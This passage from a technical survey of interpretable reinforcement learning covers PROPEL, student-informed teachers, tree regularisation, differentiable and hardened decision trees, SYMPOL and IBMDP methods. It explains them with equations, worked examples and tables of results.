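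An exact correction for a whole episode would multiply the ratios of all its steps. If each of 200 ratios were 1.05, the product would be about 17,000. The update above avoids products this large by using only the current step's ratio, but it does not correct for the formulas' other choices in the episode, which affect the states reached and the later rewards.

The formulas can also produce impossible probabilities. For cart-pole, the best one was

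$$P(\text{left}) = 0.52 - 2\,\theta - 0.595\,\dot\theta$$

where θ is the pole's angle and $\dot\theta$ its angular velocity. If the pole leans right by 0.2 and is falling further right at 0.5, this gives a probability of −0.18. Dutta and colleagues replace negative probabilities with 0.5. The formula thus stops favouring a push to the right in the very states where the pole most needs one.

### What the formulas contributed

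Dutta and colleagues compared their agent with one that used REINFORCE alone. These are the average returns after 2,000 episodes, with standard deviations over five runs:

| Task | With formulas | REINFORCE alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 198.1 ± 2.2 | 188.6 ± 8.1 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −109.9 ± 46.0 | −161.5 ± 102.0 |
| Lunar Lander | −274.9 ± 83.4 | −294.7 ± 66.5 |

Only the cart-pole result is reasonably clear. In *Interpretable Policy Extraction with Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Dutta, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger network and got 196 against 184. On Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land between two flags, neither agent came close to landing reliably. REINFORCE usually needs about 20,000 episodes for that task. Returns also dipped after episode 500, when the formulas began to take effect, and Dutta and colleagues attribute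 this to formulas that did not yet fit well.

The network chose most of the agent's actions, so the returns do not show how well a formula would perform alone. The Lunar Lander formula itself gives some indication, because it sets the side engines using a product that includes a variable equal to 1 when one of the legs touches the ground and 0 otherwise. A craft flown by this formula would never use its side engines in the air. The formulas were much less informative in a molecule-design task, where the state had 1,024 yes/no features and the search produced nested cosines of these features.

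An engineer could read each formula before it is used to choose actions, which is an advantage over a network. But this method does little to make the network's policy simpler. The importance weights are meant to cancel the formulas' bias towards certain actions, so the network is still trained to maximise its own return, whether or not a short formula can express the resulting policy.

### Returning to a program after every improvement

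Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, put the program at the centre of training. Their method, PROPEL, follows on from PIRL and uses similar programs, which switch between PID controllers. A second version uses decision trees. One round works like this:

1. Take the current program π. In the first round, this can be a simple hand-written controller or a program extracted from a network.
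2. Add a new neural network f as a correction, so that the action in state s becomes π(s) + λf(s). The factor λ is small, which keeps the combined controller close to the program.
3. Hold the program fixed and train the network for a number of steps with a policy-gradient algorithm.
4. Let the combined controller act, and fit a new program to its actions.
5. Let the new program act, label the states it reaches with the combined controller's actions, and fit the program again. Repeat this several times, as in DAgger.
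6. Discard the network and start the next round from the new program.

Suppose an insulin program gives k units for every 50 milligrams per decilitre above the target. With k currently at 1, it gives 1 unit when glucose is 50 above the target and 2 units when it is 100 above. The network learns to add 0.4 units to the first dose and 0.2 to the second, so the combined controller gives 1.4 and 2.2. No value of k produces both doses. The closest, by squared error, is 1.16, so the new program gives 1.16 and 2.32 units. It keeps part of the improvement, but its larger dose now exceeds the combined controller's.

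### PROPEL as mirror descent

Mirror descent is a family of methods for finding the best option in a restricted set. It takes a step in the direction of improvement, ignoring the restriction, and then moves to the nearest option in the set. In PROPEL, the restricted set Π contains the allowed programs, and the larger space contains programs with neural corrections. With squared distance, the two steps are

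$$h_t = \pi_{t-1} - \eta\,\hat\nabla J(\pi_{t-1}), \qquad \pi_t \approx \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\lVert \pi - h_t\rVert^2$$

J is now the expected cost, so lower is better, η is the step size, and $\hat\nabla J$ is an estimate of the gradient. The second step is the *projection*. Programs often have no usable gradient, but PROPEL takes gradients only for the network, so it does not need one.

Verma, Le and colleagues prove a limit on how far the programs from T rounds fall short, on average, of the best allowed program:

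$$\bar J_T - J^{*} \;\le\; C\left(\beta + \sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon + 1/T}\right)$$

Here $\bar J_T$ is the expected average cost of the T programs, $J^{*}$ is the cost of the best allowed program, and C is a constant that does not depend on T. The theorem assumes that in every round, the variance of the gradient estimates is at most σ² and their bias (average error) is at most β. It also assumes that the projection error, which is the distance between the program the search finds and the best-fitting program, is at most ε in every round. For example, if C = 1, σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the bound is about 0.19 after 100 rounds and 0.15 after 10,000. More training cannot bring it below 0.15 because the bias and projection error remain, but these errors do not build up from round to round.

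The theorem also assumes that the cost is convex in the policy, so the average of two policies never has a higher cost than the average of their costs. Control problems often violate this assumption. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, both work, but their average drives into it. The proof also requires a convex set of programs, which Verma, Le and colleagues obtain by allowing random mixtures of programs. Because regret is measured against the best program in the set, low regret does not mean good driving if the programming language is too limited.

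### Results in driving and simple control

Verma, Le and colleagues tested PROPEL on the racing simulator TORCS with 25 runs per track. PIRL and VIPER extracted controllers from networks already trained with DDPG, a policy-gradient algorithm. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and the share of runs that ended in a crash. "None" means that more than half the runs failed to complete a lap.

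| Controller | G-Track | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting program | 313 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| Neural network | 79 (24%) | 101 (40%) | None (68%) | None (92%) |
| Program from PIRL | 108 (24%) | 163 (40%) | None (68%) | None (92%) |
| Tree from VIPER | 84 (24%) | 111 (40%) | None (68%) | None (92%) |
| Program from PROPEL | 94 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
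| Tree from PROPEL | 78 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |

PROPEL also crashed far less often than the network during training, which matters for safety. REVEL, a later method, adds formal verification to the same scheme.

Much of PROPEL's advantage on the two hardest tracks depended on starting from the hand-written program, which was slow but never crashed. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead, it failed on those tracks exactly as often as PIRL and VIPER. It still did better than both on G-Track, crashing in 12% of runs with programs and 16% with trees. Comparing PROPEL with a network that also started from the hand-written program would have separated the effect of the starting point from that of the repeated projections.

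The two simpler control tasks are better evidence for the projections, because the starting program was almost useless there. In mountain car, it scored 0.6, while PROPEL's programs reached 95.6 and its trees 96.6, close to the network's 97.2. PIRL and VIPER reached only 67.0 and 64.9. In a task that requires swinging up a pendulum, PROPEL's trees scored −139 and the network −133, while VIPER scored −394.

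Verma, Le and colleagues also ran each controller on the four tracks it had not trained on. PROPEL's programs finished in 10 of the 20 combinations of training and test track and the networks in 2, though the networks had never mastered two of the training tracks. The programs were also slower than the networks on the tracks that both could finish, so cautious driving, which is how Rajabpour and colleagues explain the results of PIRL's programs, may explain these results too.

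### Teachers that a student cannot imitate

PROPEL keeps the network close to the program by starting each round from the program. Another approach lets the teacher continue learning but restricts it to behaviour that the student can copy. Most of this research comes from robotics, where teachers trained in a simulator often receive information that the real robot will lack.

Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, call a teacher *inimitable* if it relies on information the student lacks and the student can therefore learn only the average of its actions. In their example, a tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and only the teacher knows which. Opening the safe door earns 2 points if it is the left one and 1 point if it is the right one, and opening the wrong door earns nothing. The teacher always opens the safe door, so a student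 that imitates it opens each door half the time and earns 0.75 points on average, less than the 1 point it would average by always opening the left door.

A small tree has the same problem even if it receives all the teacher's information, because it must treat all states in a leaf alike, just as the student must treat both tiger positions alike. The one-test tree in the left/right/stop example had this problem.

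Training the two together solves the door game. Suppose both policies start by choosing left with probability 0.5. After a small update, the teacher's probability of choosing left rises to 0.60 when left is safe, but falls only to 0.45 when right is safe, because the smaller reward produces a smaller change. The student imitates the average, 0.525. The teacher is then reset to the student's policy, so the next round starts from 0.525. Over many rounds, both policies approach always choosing left, which is the best policy for the student. A fully trained teacher would have shown the student only which door is safe each time, while the small updates also reflect how much each choice is worth.

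The same mechanism would, in principle, lead the one-test tree to stop in every state, which is the best it can do.

### Penalising the teacher where the student cannot follow

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, start from a bound, similar to those for distillation, on how much return a student loses if its actions differ from the teacher's. Instead of changing only the student to reduce this difference, they also change the teacher. Its objective is

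$$\tilde J(\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r(s,a) - D_{KL}\bigl(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ is the student, and the average is over the teacher's own episodes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are equal. If the student chooses between two actions at random, a teacher with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.37 from it. With 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is only 0.02.

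The gradient of this objective has two parts:

$$\nabla\tilde J = \mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[(R(\tau)-D(\tau))\,\nabla\log p(\tau)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[\nabla D(\tau)\bigr]$$

Here τ is an episode, p(τ) is its probability under the teacher, and R(τ) and D(τ) are the episode's total discounted reward and divergence. The first part works like an ordinary reward with a penalty, so the teacher learns to avoid situations in which the student would act differently. The second part changes the teacher's action probabilities directly, moving them closer to the student's in the situations the teacher does visit.

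In a simple maze, the teacher could tell safe cells from lava, but the student could not. A teacher trained without the penalty took the path between the lava cells, which no student could copy. A teacher trained with the penalty walked around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test.

Messikommer and colleagues also trained students that had to use camera images:

| Student | Drone avoids obstacles | Robot arm opens a drawer |
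|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5% | 16% |
| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| Joint training, teacher ignores the student | 38% | 61% |
| Joint training, teacher adapts to the student | 46% | 88% |

All the drone teachers succeeded in over 98% of flights, so the students' failures did not come from bad teachers. The adapted teacher learned to turn the drone's camera in the direction of flight, which let the student see the obstacles. For the drone, the gain from adapting the teacher was small compared with the variation between the three training runs, but it was larger for the drawer. Changing the drawer teacher's probabilities directly mattered more than the reward penalty. The direct changes alone gave 74% success, while the penalty alone gave 47%, with very large differences between runs.

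### Guided Policy Optimization

Li, Xie and Lu turn the procedure from the door game into a general method. In each round, the teacher, called the guider, acts and improves by reinforcement learning. The student, called the learner, imitates the guider, and the guider then copies the learner's policy. They prove that if the guider improves by mirror descent, the learner's policy also follows mirror descent, restricted to the policies the learner can express. The scheme is the same as PROPEL's, except that the guider starts each round as a copy of the learner instead of as a correction to it. The result assumes that the guider can represent any policy and that every step is exact.

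In practice, Li, Xie and Lu found that sending the guider all the way back can slow learning, because a learner is sometimes only late and would catch up. They use two losses instead:

$$L(\mu) = L_{RL}(\mu) + \alpha\,D_{KL}(\mu\,\Vert\,\pi), \qquad L(\pi) = D_{KL}(\mu\,\Vert\,\pi) + \alpha\,L_{RL}(\pi)$$

Here μ is the guider, π is the learner, and $L_{RL}$ is the usual loss for the PPO algorithm, which falls as a policy earns more reward. The weight α rises when the two policies are too far apart and falls when they are close. A high α constrains the guider more and makes the learner rely more on rewards than on imitation. A second version of the method stops an update to the guider once the guider's probability for an action differs too much from the learner's.

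They tested the method on simulated robots, where the learner received noisy readings without joint velocities, and on 15 card and board games that require memory. In the robot tasks, both versions generally did better than PPO, even when PPO's value function could use the full information during training. Methods with a teacher trained in advance worked well on only two of the robots, and got worse quickly as the noise increased. On one hard memory game, however, both versions of the new method did worse than plain PPO, because the guider had advanced beyond what the learner could imitate.

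The students in both studies are neural networks, so the results do not show that a tree or a formula would benefit in the same way. The teacher's penalty would be easy to adapt, because its gradient requires only the student's action probabilities, not a differentiable student. A tree can supply these probabilities as long as no leaf gives an action a probability of zero. The student's own loss is harder to adapt, because $L_{RL}(\pi)$ requires a gradient through the student. Li, Xie and Lu also tried a version without this term, in which the student only imitates. This version would be the easiest to use with an ordinary decision tree. It solved the door games, but in the robot tasks it generally did worse than PPO with a fully informed value function.

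One earlier method does adapt a teacher to a readable student. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) learns *state machines*, controllers that switch between a few modes. To leave a tight parking space, for example, a car drives forwards to the left until it is close to the car in front, then backwards to the right, and repeats this until it is free. The teacher is an optimiser that plans sequences of actions, rather than a neural policy. As Rajabpour and colleagues describe it, the plans must earn a high return and stay close to what the current state machine would do. The student then groups the planned actions into modes and searches for conditions that switch between them.

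Inala and colleagues report that the state machines could handle more repetitions than they had seen in training, while neural policies could not. Rajabpour and colleagues found that simple changes to training also improved the networks' generalisation on the parking task. This weakens the claim that state machines generalise better, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that a teacher can adapt to a readable student.

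### What the restriction can cost

An agent that has to stay close to a simple model may never find good behaviour that the model cannot express. On the Aalborg track, the median lap time over all runs was 147 seconds for PROPEL's programs and 101 seconds for the networks. Messikommer and colleagues got their best drawer result, 95%, with the lightest penalty they tried, while three heavier penalties gave between 77% and 88%. But the drawer teacher earned a higher return with the penalty than without it, perhaps because it learned to grasp the handle in one attempt.

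Projection can also erase small improvements before they add up. Suppose a tree can only give insulin in whole units and currently gives 2. If the network learns to add 0.2 units, the best-fitting tree still gives 2. PROPEL then discards the network, so the next round starts from the same tree. Larger corrections would avoid this problem, but they also move the combined controller further from anything the tree can imitate.

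Engineers may also not notice that the restriction has lowered the agent's return. In the left/right/stop example, an agent restricted to a one-test tree would learn to stop everywhere, and nothing in the training would indicate that a larger tree could earn more. With post-hoc extraction, the gap between the network's return and the tree's would show that the tree was too small. Engineers who restrict the agent from the start can get the same information only by also training an unrestricted network.

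### Penalising networks that need a large tree

Engineers could also reward the network for simplicity in general, without tying it to one particular student. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) notes that a small tree can waste its limited capacity when it imitates a complex policy. Training the network to behave like a small tree should reduce this waste.

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, developed such a method, *tree regularisation*, for medical prediction and speech recognition. The network minimises its prediction error plus a penalty λΩ(W), where W stands for its weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate Ω, an algorithm fits a decision tree to the network's current predictions and counts how many tests an average case passes through:

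$$\Omega(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{PathLength}(\text{tree}_W, x_n)$$

The cart-pole tree from *BASIL* needs one test for some states and two for the others. If the two groups of states were equally common, its average path length would be 1.5.

This penalty has no gradient because fitting a tree is not a smooth operation. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to predict the path length from the main network's weights, and use the gradient of that prediction. Like a surrogate for a changing agent, this predictor can go out of date, since weights from early in training provide little information about the current network. They therefore train it only on recent weights and random ones, and update it every 25 passes through the data. On the speech data, this added less than 4% to the average training time.

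For intensive-care patients with sepsis, the penalty improved predictions wherever the matching tree had to be small. When the trees' average paths were 2 to 10 tests long, the penalised networks scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher on AUC than networks with standard penalties. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary decision trees trained directly on the data usually did worse than the penalised networks. The matching trees were also stable when the penalty was strong. In an artificial task, 7 of 10 independent runs led to trees with exactly the same structure, which would help someone who has to keep interpreting a model as it is refitted.

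The trees still agreed with their networks on only 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the task, and agreement was lowest for predicting deaths in hospital. In a controller, these mismatches could also build up over an episode. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) addresses poor fits by using several small trees, each for a context that people can recognise. For insulin dosing, there might be one tree for mealtimes and another for the night.

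Neither study used reinforcement learning. With an agent, the cases over which Ω averages would change as it visits new states, and the average path could be short even if the tree had a long, complicated branch for rare emergencies. But engineers can vary λ to see how much performance they lose by favoring simplicity. Wu and colleagues trained networks with many values of λ and compared accuracy with path length. Doing this for an agent would require a complete training run for each value.

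*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) applies a related idea to reinforcement learning for planning bridge maintenance. Its policy is a soft tree, a differentiable model whose tests can give answers between yes and no. A regularisation term during training prepares the tree for simplification. After training, engineers convert it into a tree with yes-or-no tests on weighted sums of features, and remove features with small weights. There is no separate teacher, so the regularisation acts directly on the policy that learns from the rewards.

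## Training the readable controller directly with gradients

The bridge-maintenance method trains the tree directly on the rewards, so there is no teacher that the tree might be too simple to imitate. However, trees are hard to train by gradient descent.

Gradient descent can train the actions of an ordinary tree, but not its tests. As in the earlier example with the pole's angle, the gradient with respect to a test's threshold is zero almost everywhere. The choice of feature can't be adjusted gradually either, because there is no intermediate step between a test on the angle and a test on the angular velocity. A leaf, however, can hold a probability for each action, and a policy-gradient algorithm can raise or lower these probabilities smoothly.

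### Replacing yes/no tests with gradual ones

Silva and colleagues make the tests trainable with soft trees, which they call *differentiable decision trees*. Each test returns the probability of a "yes":

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\beta^\top x-\varphi)}}$$

Here x is the state, β holds a weight for each feature, φ is the threshold and α sets how steeply the test changes from no to yes. If the test uses only the angle, with a threshold of 0.1 and a steepness of 10, the probability of "yes" is 0.27 at an angle of 0, 0.5 at 0.1 and 0.73 at 0.2.

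A state no longer ends up in a single leaf. It reaches every leaf with some probability, which is the product of the probabilities along the path. The policy averages over the leaves:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_{\ell}P_\ell(x)\,q_\ell(a)$$

where $P_\ell(x)$ is the probability of reaching leaf ℓ and $q_\ell(a)$ is the probability that this leaf gives to action a. Every part of this formula has a gradient, so an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm can adjust the whole tree at once.

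A very large steepness α makes the soft tree practically a hard one, but the gradient with respect to the threshold has size αp(1−p), which then shrinks quickly away from the threshold. For a state 0.1 away, it is about 2 when α is 10 and about 0.005 when α is 100, so the steeper tree learns almost nothing from that state.

Silva and colleagues also examined whether Q-learning or policy gradients suit these trees better. They used a row of four states in which the agent should move towards the middle, so the best threshold is 2.5. They set the leaves to suitable values and calculated where the updates would stop changing the threshold. Q-learning had five such points, only one at the correct threshold. The policy gradient had one, at 2.465 or 2.535 depending on the starting state. The problem is tiny and almost everything in it was held fixed, but the result led them to train their trees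 with PPO.

### What hardening can destroy

A soft tree is hard to read because every test mixes all the features and every leaf contributes to every action, so Silva and colleagues *harden* it after training. They keep only the feature with the largest weight in each test, rescale the threshold to match, and replace the gradual output with a yes or no. They also keep only the most probable action in each leaf.

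A cart-pole tree with a single test shows what can go wrong. Suppose "yes" means push right, "no" means push left, and training has produced

$$p(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\theta+0.9\,\dot\theta)}}$$

The pole leans right by 0.05 but is swinging left at 0.5. The sum in the brackets is 0.05 − 0.45 = −0.40, so the soft tree pushes right with a probability of 0.02. It almost certainly pushes left, towards where the pole is about to fall. Hardening keeps only the angle, because its weight of 1 is slightly larger than the velocity's 0.9, and the test becomes "is the angle above 0?". The hardened tree therefore pushes right, which speeds up the swing. It switches direction only once the pole has passed the vertical, so the swings tend to grow until the pole falls.

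Hardening can also do damage when a test uses only one feature. If the two leaves output forces of +10 and −10 newtons and the probability of "yes" is 0.55, the soft tree applies their weighted average of 1 newton, while the hardened tree applies 10.

*Information loss* is the name that *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives to such a discrepancy between the policy an agent trained and the policy engineers finally use. Silva and colleagues' average returns show how much it varies between tasks:

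| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Neural network | Tree fitted to recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 66.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 | −280.9 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 | −3.0 |

The hardened wildfire tree is a good example of a readable policy. It never sends a drone south or east, because the simulated fires always spread northwest. A firefighter reading the tree could see at once that it would be useless for a fire spreading southeast. But on Lunar Lander, hardening lowered the score by 186 points, and the resulting controller does not land reliably.

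Silva and colleagues emphasise that their hardened trees earned up to seven times as much reward as trees fitted to recordings by plain behaviour cloning, but that baseline was unusually weak. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, got 446 to 476 points on cart-pole from trees copied from a network. Their hardened soft trees scored only 128 points on the same task, compared with 499.5 for Silva and colleagues. Tree size may explain part of this difference, because each additional test is another place where hardening can change the action. Silva and colleagues considered trees with 2 to 32 leaves, while Marton and colleagues used a depth of 7, which allows up to 128 leaves.

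### Hardening inside the training loop

If hardening changes the policy, the agent could train with hard tests from the start and adapt to them. *Interpretable continuous control trees* are trained this way. Paleja, Chen and colleagues developed them in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) for tasks such as steering, where the action is a number.

Every time the agent needs an action, the tree goes through these steps:

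1. In each test, keep the feature with the largest weight and ignore the others.
2. Answer each test with yes or no, and follow the answers to one leaf.
3. In that leaf, keep a fixed number of features and calculate the action from them with a linear formula.
4. During training, add random variation to the action so that the agent explores.

The agent thus acts with a hard tree throughout training. For the update, the program pretends that the choices were gradual. This is the *straight-through* trick, and it combines a hard and a soft version of each choice:

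$$h = h_{\text{hard}} + h_{\text{soft}} - \text{copy}(h_{\text{soft}})$$

The copy has the same value as the soft version, but the program treats it as a constant when it calculates gradients. If the soft answer is 0.95 and the hard answer is 1, h equals 1 + 0.95 − 0.95, which is 1, but its gradient is that of the soft answer. A threshold can therefore keep moving in small steps until it passes a recorded state and the action there changes.

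The method removes the mismatch between training and use, but its gradient is approximate. The update follows the slope of a function that the agent is not using, so even an arbitrarily small step may lower the return.

Paleja and colleagues tested the trees on two standard control tasks and four driving tasks, with five runs each. In the ring and figure-8 tasks, the agent drives one car among simulated human drivers and has to keep the traffic flowing. The table gives average returns. The two columns for control trees differ in whether a leaf contains a constant action or a formula with two features.

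| Task | Soft tree | Soft tree, hardened afterwards | Tree copied with DAgger | Control tree, constant leaves | Control tree, two features per leaf | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 5 | 777 | 984 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lunar Lander | 226 | −452 | 185 | 192 | 258 | 299 |
| Lane keeping | 465 | −43,526 | 395 | 374 | 459 | 478 |
| Single-lane ring | 120.9 | 68.1 | 121.5 | 120.5 | 121.9 | 121.7 |
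| Multi-lane ring | 1,248 | 665 | 1,249 | 1,272 | 1,280 | 1,012 |
| Figure-8 | 1,033 | 323 | 1,114 | 1,004 | 1,089 | 1,104 |

Hardening soft trees after training severely reduced performance on almost every task. The figure of 5 for the pendulum slightly exaggerates the difference, because that soft tree had only two leaves, while the control tree with constant leaves needed 32 leaves to reach 984. A soft tree can blend the outputs of two leaves to produce any force between them, so a small one may do well before hardening and be useless afterward. On the driving tasks, the soft trees and control trees both had 16 leaves, and the control trees still did far better.

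The advantage over extraction is much smaller. With constant leaves, the control trees did better than the trees copied with DAgger on three tasks and worse on three others, and the DAgger tree had the highest figure-8 score of any method. But the copied trees needed a network with more than 67,000 parameters as a teacher, and the control trees reached similar returns without one.

Formulas in the leaves made a greater difference. With two features per leaf, four leaves were enough for the pendulum and eight for Lunar Lander, and no tree had more than 205 parameters. One Lunar Lander tree with one feature per leaf sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2 when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is positive. A person can calculate this by hand, though it is less obvious why the numbers are right.

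Paleja and colleagues report that their trees beat neural networks by up to 33% in driving. That figure comes from the multi-lane ring and matches a comparison with the average score of three networks of different sizes, but the best of the three scored 1,240, about 3% below the tree. Paleja and colleagues also prove that such trees can approximate any continuous function, but the proof allows as many leaves as necessary, so it doesn't show that trees small enough to read can do the same.

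### SYMPOL

Marton and colleagues' SYMPOL uses PPO and the straight-through trick to train ordinary decision trees, with one feature per test and no formulas in the leaves. Each test stores a score and a separate threshold for every feature. To choose an action, the program takes the feature with the highest score, compares it with that feature's threshold and rounds the result to yes or no. When it updates the tree, it passes the gradients through as if there had been no rounding. Because each feature has its own threshold, a test that switches from angle to angular velocity does not have to reuse the threshold learned for the angle.

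Trees trained this way are less stable than networks. If the top test changes, many states suddenly go down a different branch, where the leaves have learned actions for other states. Marton and colleagues use two main remedies:

- They base later updates on more experience. The number of steps between updates grows during training to 128 times its starting value, and the batches for calculating gradients grow at the same rate.
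- They regularly shrink the feature scores and the values in the leaves. This prevents an early choice from building up a lead that later evidence cannot overcome.

Removing either remedy reduced performance. The remedies also make training harder to follow, because the tree changes less often towards the end but may change more at each update.

These are the average returns after a million steps, over five training runs with five test episodes each. The copied trees in the table have a maximum depth of 8.

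| Task | SYMPOL | Hardened soft tree | Tree copied from a network | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 128 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −205 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −221 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain car, continuous force | 94 | −10 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum swing-up | −323 | −1,343 | −854 | −191 |
| *Average number of nodes* | *50.5* | *16.5* | *291.6* | |

SYMPOL's trees were much smaller than the copied ones and did clearly better on the last task and on Lunar Lander. Replacing the simple copying method with VIPER hardly changed the results. Training for a million steps took less than 30 seconds on average, about as long as for a network. The mountain-car tree mainly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, the same rule as in Hein and colleagues' simplest formula.

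The comparison somewhat favours SYMPOL. Marton and colleagues tried 60 combinations of settings for each of SYMPOL, the soft tree and the network, and chose the best by the return of the model being trained. They then hardened the best soft tree and copied the best network. A soft tree chosen for its return after hardening might have lost less.

Information loss was measured as the difference between the trained model's return on validation episodes and the final controller's return on test episodes. Cohen's d expresses this difference in units of the typical spread, and values above 0.8 count as large. The average over the five tasks was 3.1 for hardened soft trees, 2.5 for copied trees of depth 8 and −0.02 for SYMPOL. The networks averaged 0.3 even though they were not converted, so differences of that size can arise just from selecting a model on one set of episodes and testing it on another.

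Low information loss doesn't guarantee a good controller. On Lunar Lander, SYMPOL's tree needed no conversion but still scored 298 points lower than the network, probably because a tree that tests one feature at a time and has a fixed action in each leaf is poorly suited to a smooth physical task. In grid worlds, where features are categories such as "wall" or "lava", SYMPOL did about as well as the network. On the larger of two levels with a gap in a wall of lava, it scored 0.95 to the network's 0.76.

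Unlike the soft trees, SYMPOL's policy is an ordinary decision tree after every update, so engineers can read the exact policy that is collecting the data. One experiment shows why this is useful, although Marton and colleagues read the tree only after training. In a small grid world, the agent learned to walk around lava to a goal and succeeded every time. The tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava. It had no rule for finding the goal, which was always in the same corner. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random layouts, the new tree contained tests for the goal and solved the changed levels too.

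### A network that pays for information

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* changes the task so that a neural network can solve it only by behaving like a decision tree. This avoids computing gradients through a tree.

For example, an insulin agent's glucose readings might range from 40 to 400. At the start of each decision, the policy receives only these limits, not the actual reading. The agent can either give a dose or take a small penalty to test the reading against a threshold such as 180. If the reading is higher, the known range narrows to 180 to 400, and the agent can then test again, for another penalty, or give a dose. After the dose, the range resets to 40 to 400 for the next decision.

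The policy depends only on the known ranges, so the same answers always lead to the same next step, as in a tree. To write the tree down, a program gives the network the full range, records which test it chooses, and repeats this for both possible answers until every branch ends in a dose. The resulting tree behaves identically to the network that learned the policy.

A larger penalty for each test favors simpler trees. In the left/right/stop example, checking both features incurs two penalties. At 0.1 each, the agent earns 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, which is better than stopping. At 0.6 each, it would lose 0.2, so stopping is better. Engineers can also limit the number of tests in a row, and the agent then looks for the best tree within that depth.

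The method, called CUSTARD, did well on three small tasks. On cart-pole with trees of depth 2, three versions of it scored between 198.7 and 200 out of 200, and VIPER scored 200. In a task that requires making items in the right order, CUSTARD's trees had an average depth of about 4, compared with almost 6 for VIPER's, and the returns were nearly the same. The third task, a road with a slow, safe lane and two faster lanes with potholes, was designed to bring out a difference between the methods. When the permitted tree was too shallow to avoid the potholes, CUSTARD's policy stayed in the safe lane, while VIPER, which imitated a policy that avoided them, did badly.

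### Why the modified task is hard to learn

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, tested the idea on small classification problems with known best trees. Each problem had 16 data points with two features, and a tree of depth 2 could classify them all correctly. They trained adapted versions of PPO and a related method on seven such problems, with five runs each, and neither consistently found the best tree. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also reports that CUSTARD fails to learn trees for simple tasks.

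The difficulty is that the policy can use only the current observation. After every dose, the insulin agent returns to the same range of 40 to 400, whether the patient is well or in danger, so the same action from the same observation can have very different consequences. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) describes this as the central challenge for policies without memory. Standard methods such as policy iteration assume that observations contain everything that determines what happens next, which is not true here. The best memoryless policy may also need to act at random, but a tree always chooses the same action in a given leaf.

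CUSTARD is meant to compensate by using a *critic*, a second network that receives the full state and estimates values during training. Kohler and colleagues show that a suitable algorithm with such a critic follows the correct gradient in theory. To find out why it still failed, they calculated the values and gradients exactly, then replaced one part at a time with a neural network. Approximating either the values or the policy was the main cause of failure.

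The number of situations the policy must learn also grows quickly. With d features, p possible thresholds per test and at most M tests in a row, Kohler and colleagues give an upper bound of $(2pd)^M$. The bound is 16 for two features, one threshold and two tests, but 110,592 for eight features, three thresholds and three tests.

For classification, Kohler and colleagues avoided the problem by rewriting the search for a tree as a task in which nothing relevant is hidden, which they solved reliably. Their solution does not carry over to controllers, because it depends on classification having no later states for an action to affect. Their results are consistent with CUSTARD's success on cart-pole, where many different trees work, but suggest that a poor tree from this method is weak evidence that no good tree exists.

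### Finding the best tree when the dynamics are known

If engineers know the probability of every transition, they can replace gradient descent with a systematic search. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, start from a random policy, calculate the value of every state under it, and then look for the tree that maximises

$$\sum_{i}\Phi_i\,Q^{\text{old}}\bigl(i,\text{tree}(i)\bigr)$$

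Here i is a state, tree(i) is the action that the tree chooses there, $Q^{\text{old}}$ is the action-value under the previous policy, and $\Phi_i$ is the weight of the state. SPOT then calculates new values for this tree and repeats the search. Policy gradient methods use the same objective but take a small step towards a better policy, while SPOT jumps straight to the best tree it can find. The new tree can be worse than the old one because it leads to different states, so SPOT keeps the best tree from all rounds.

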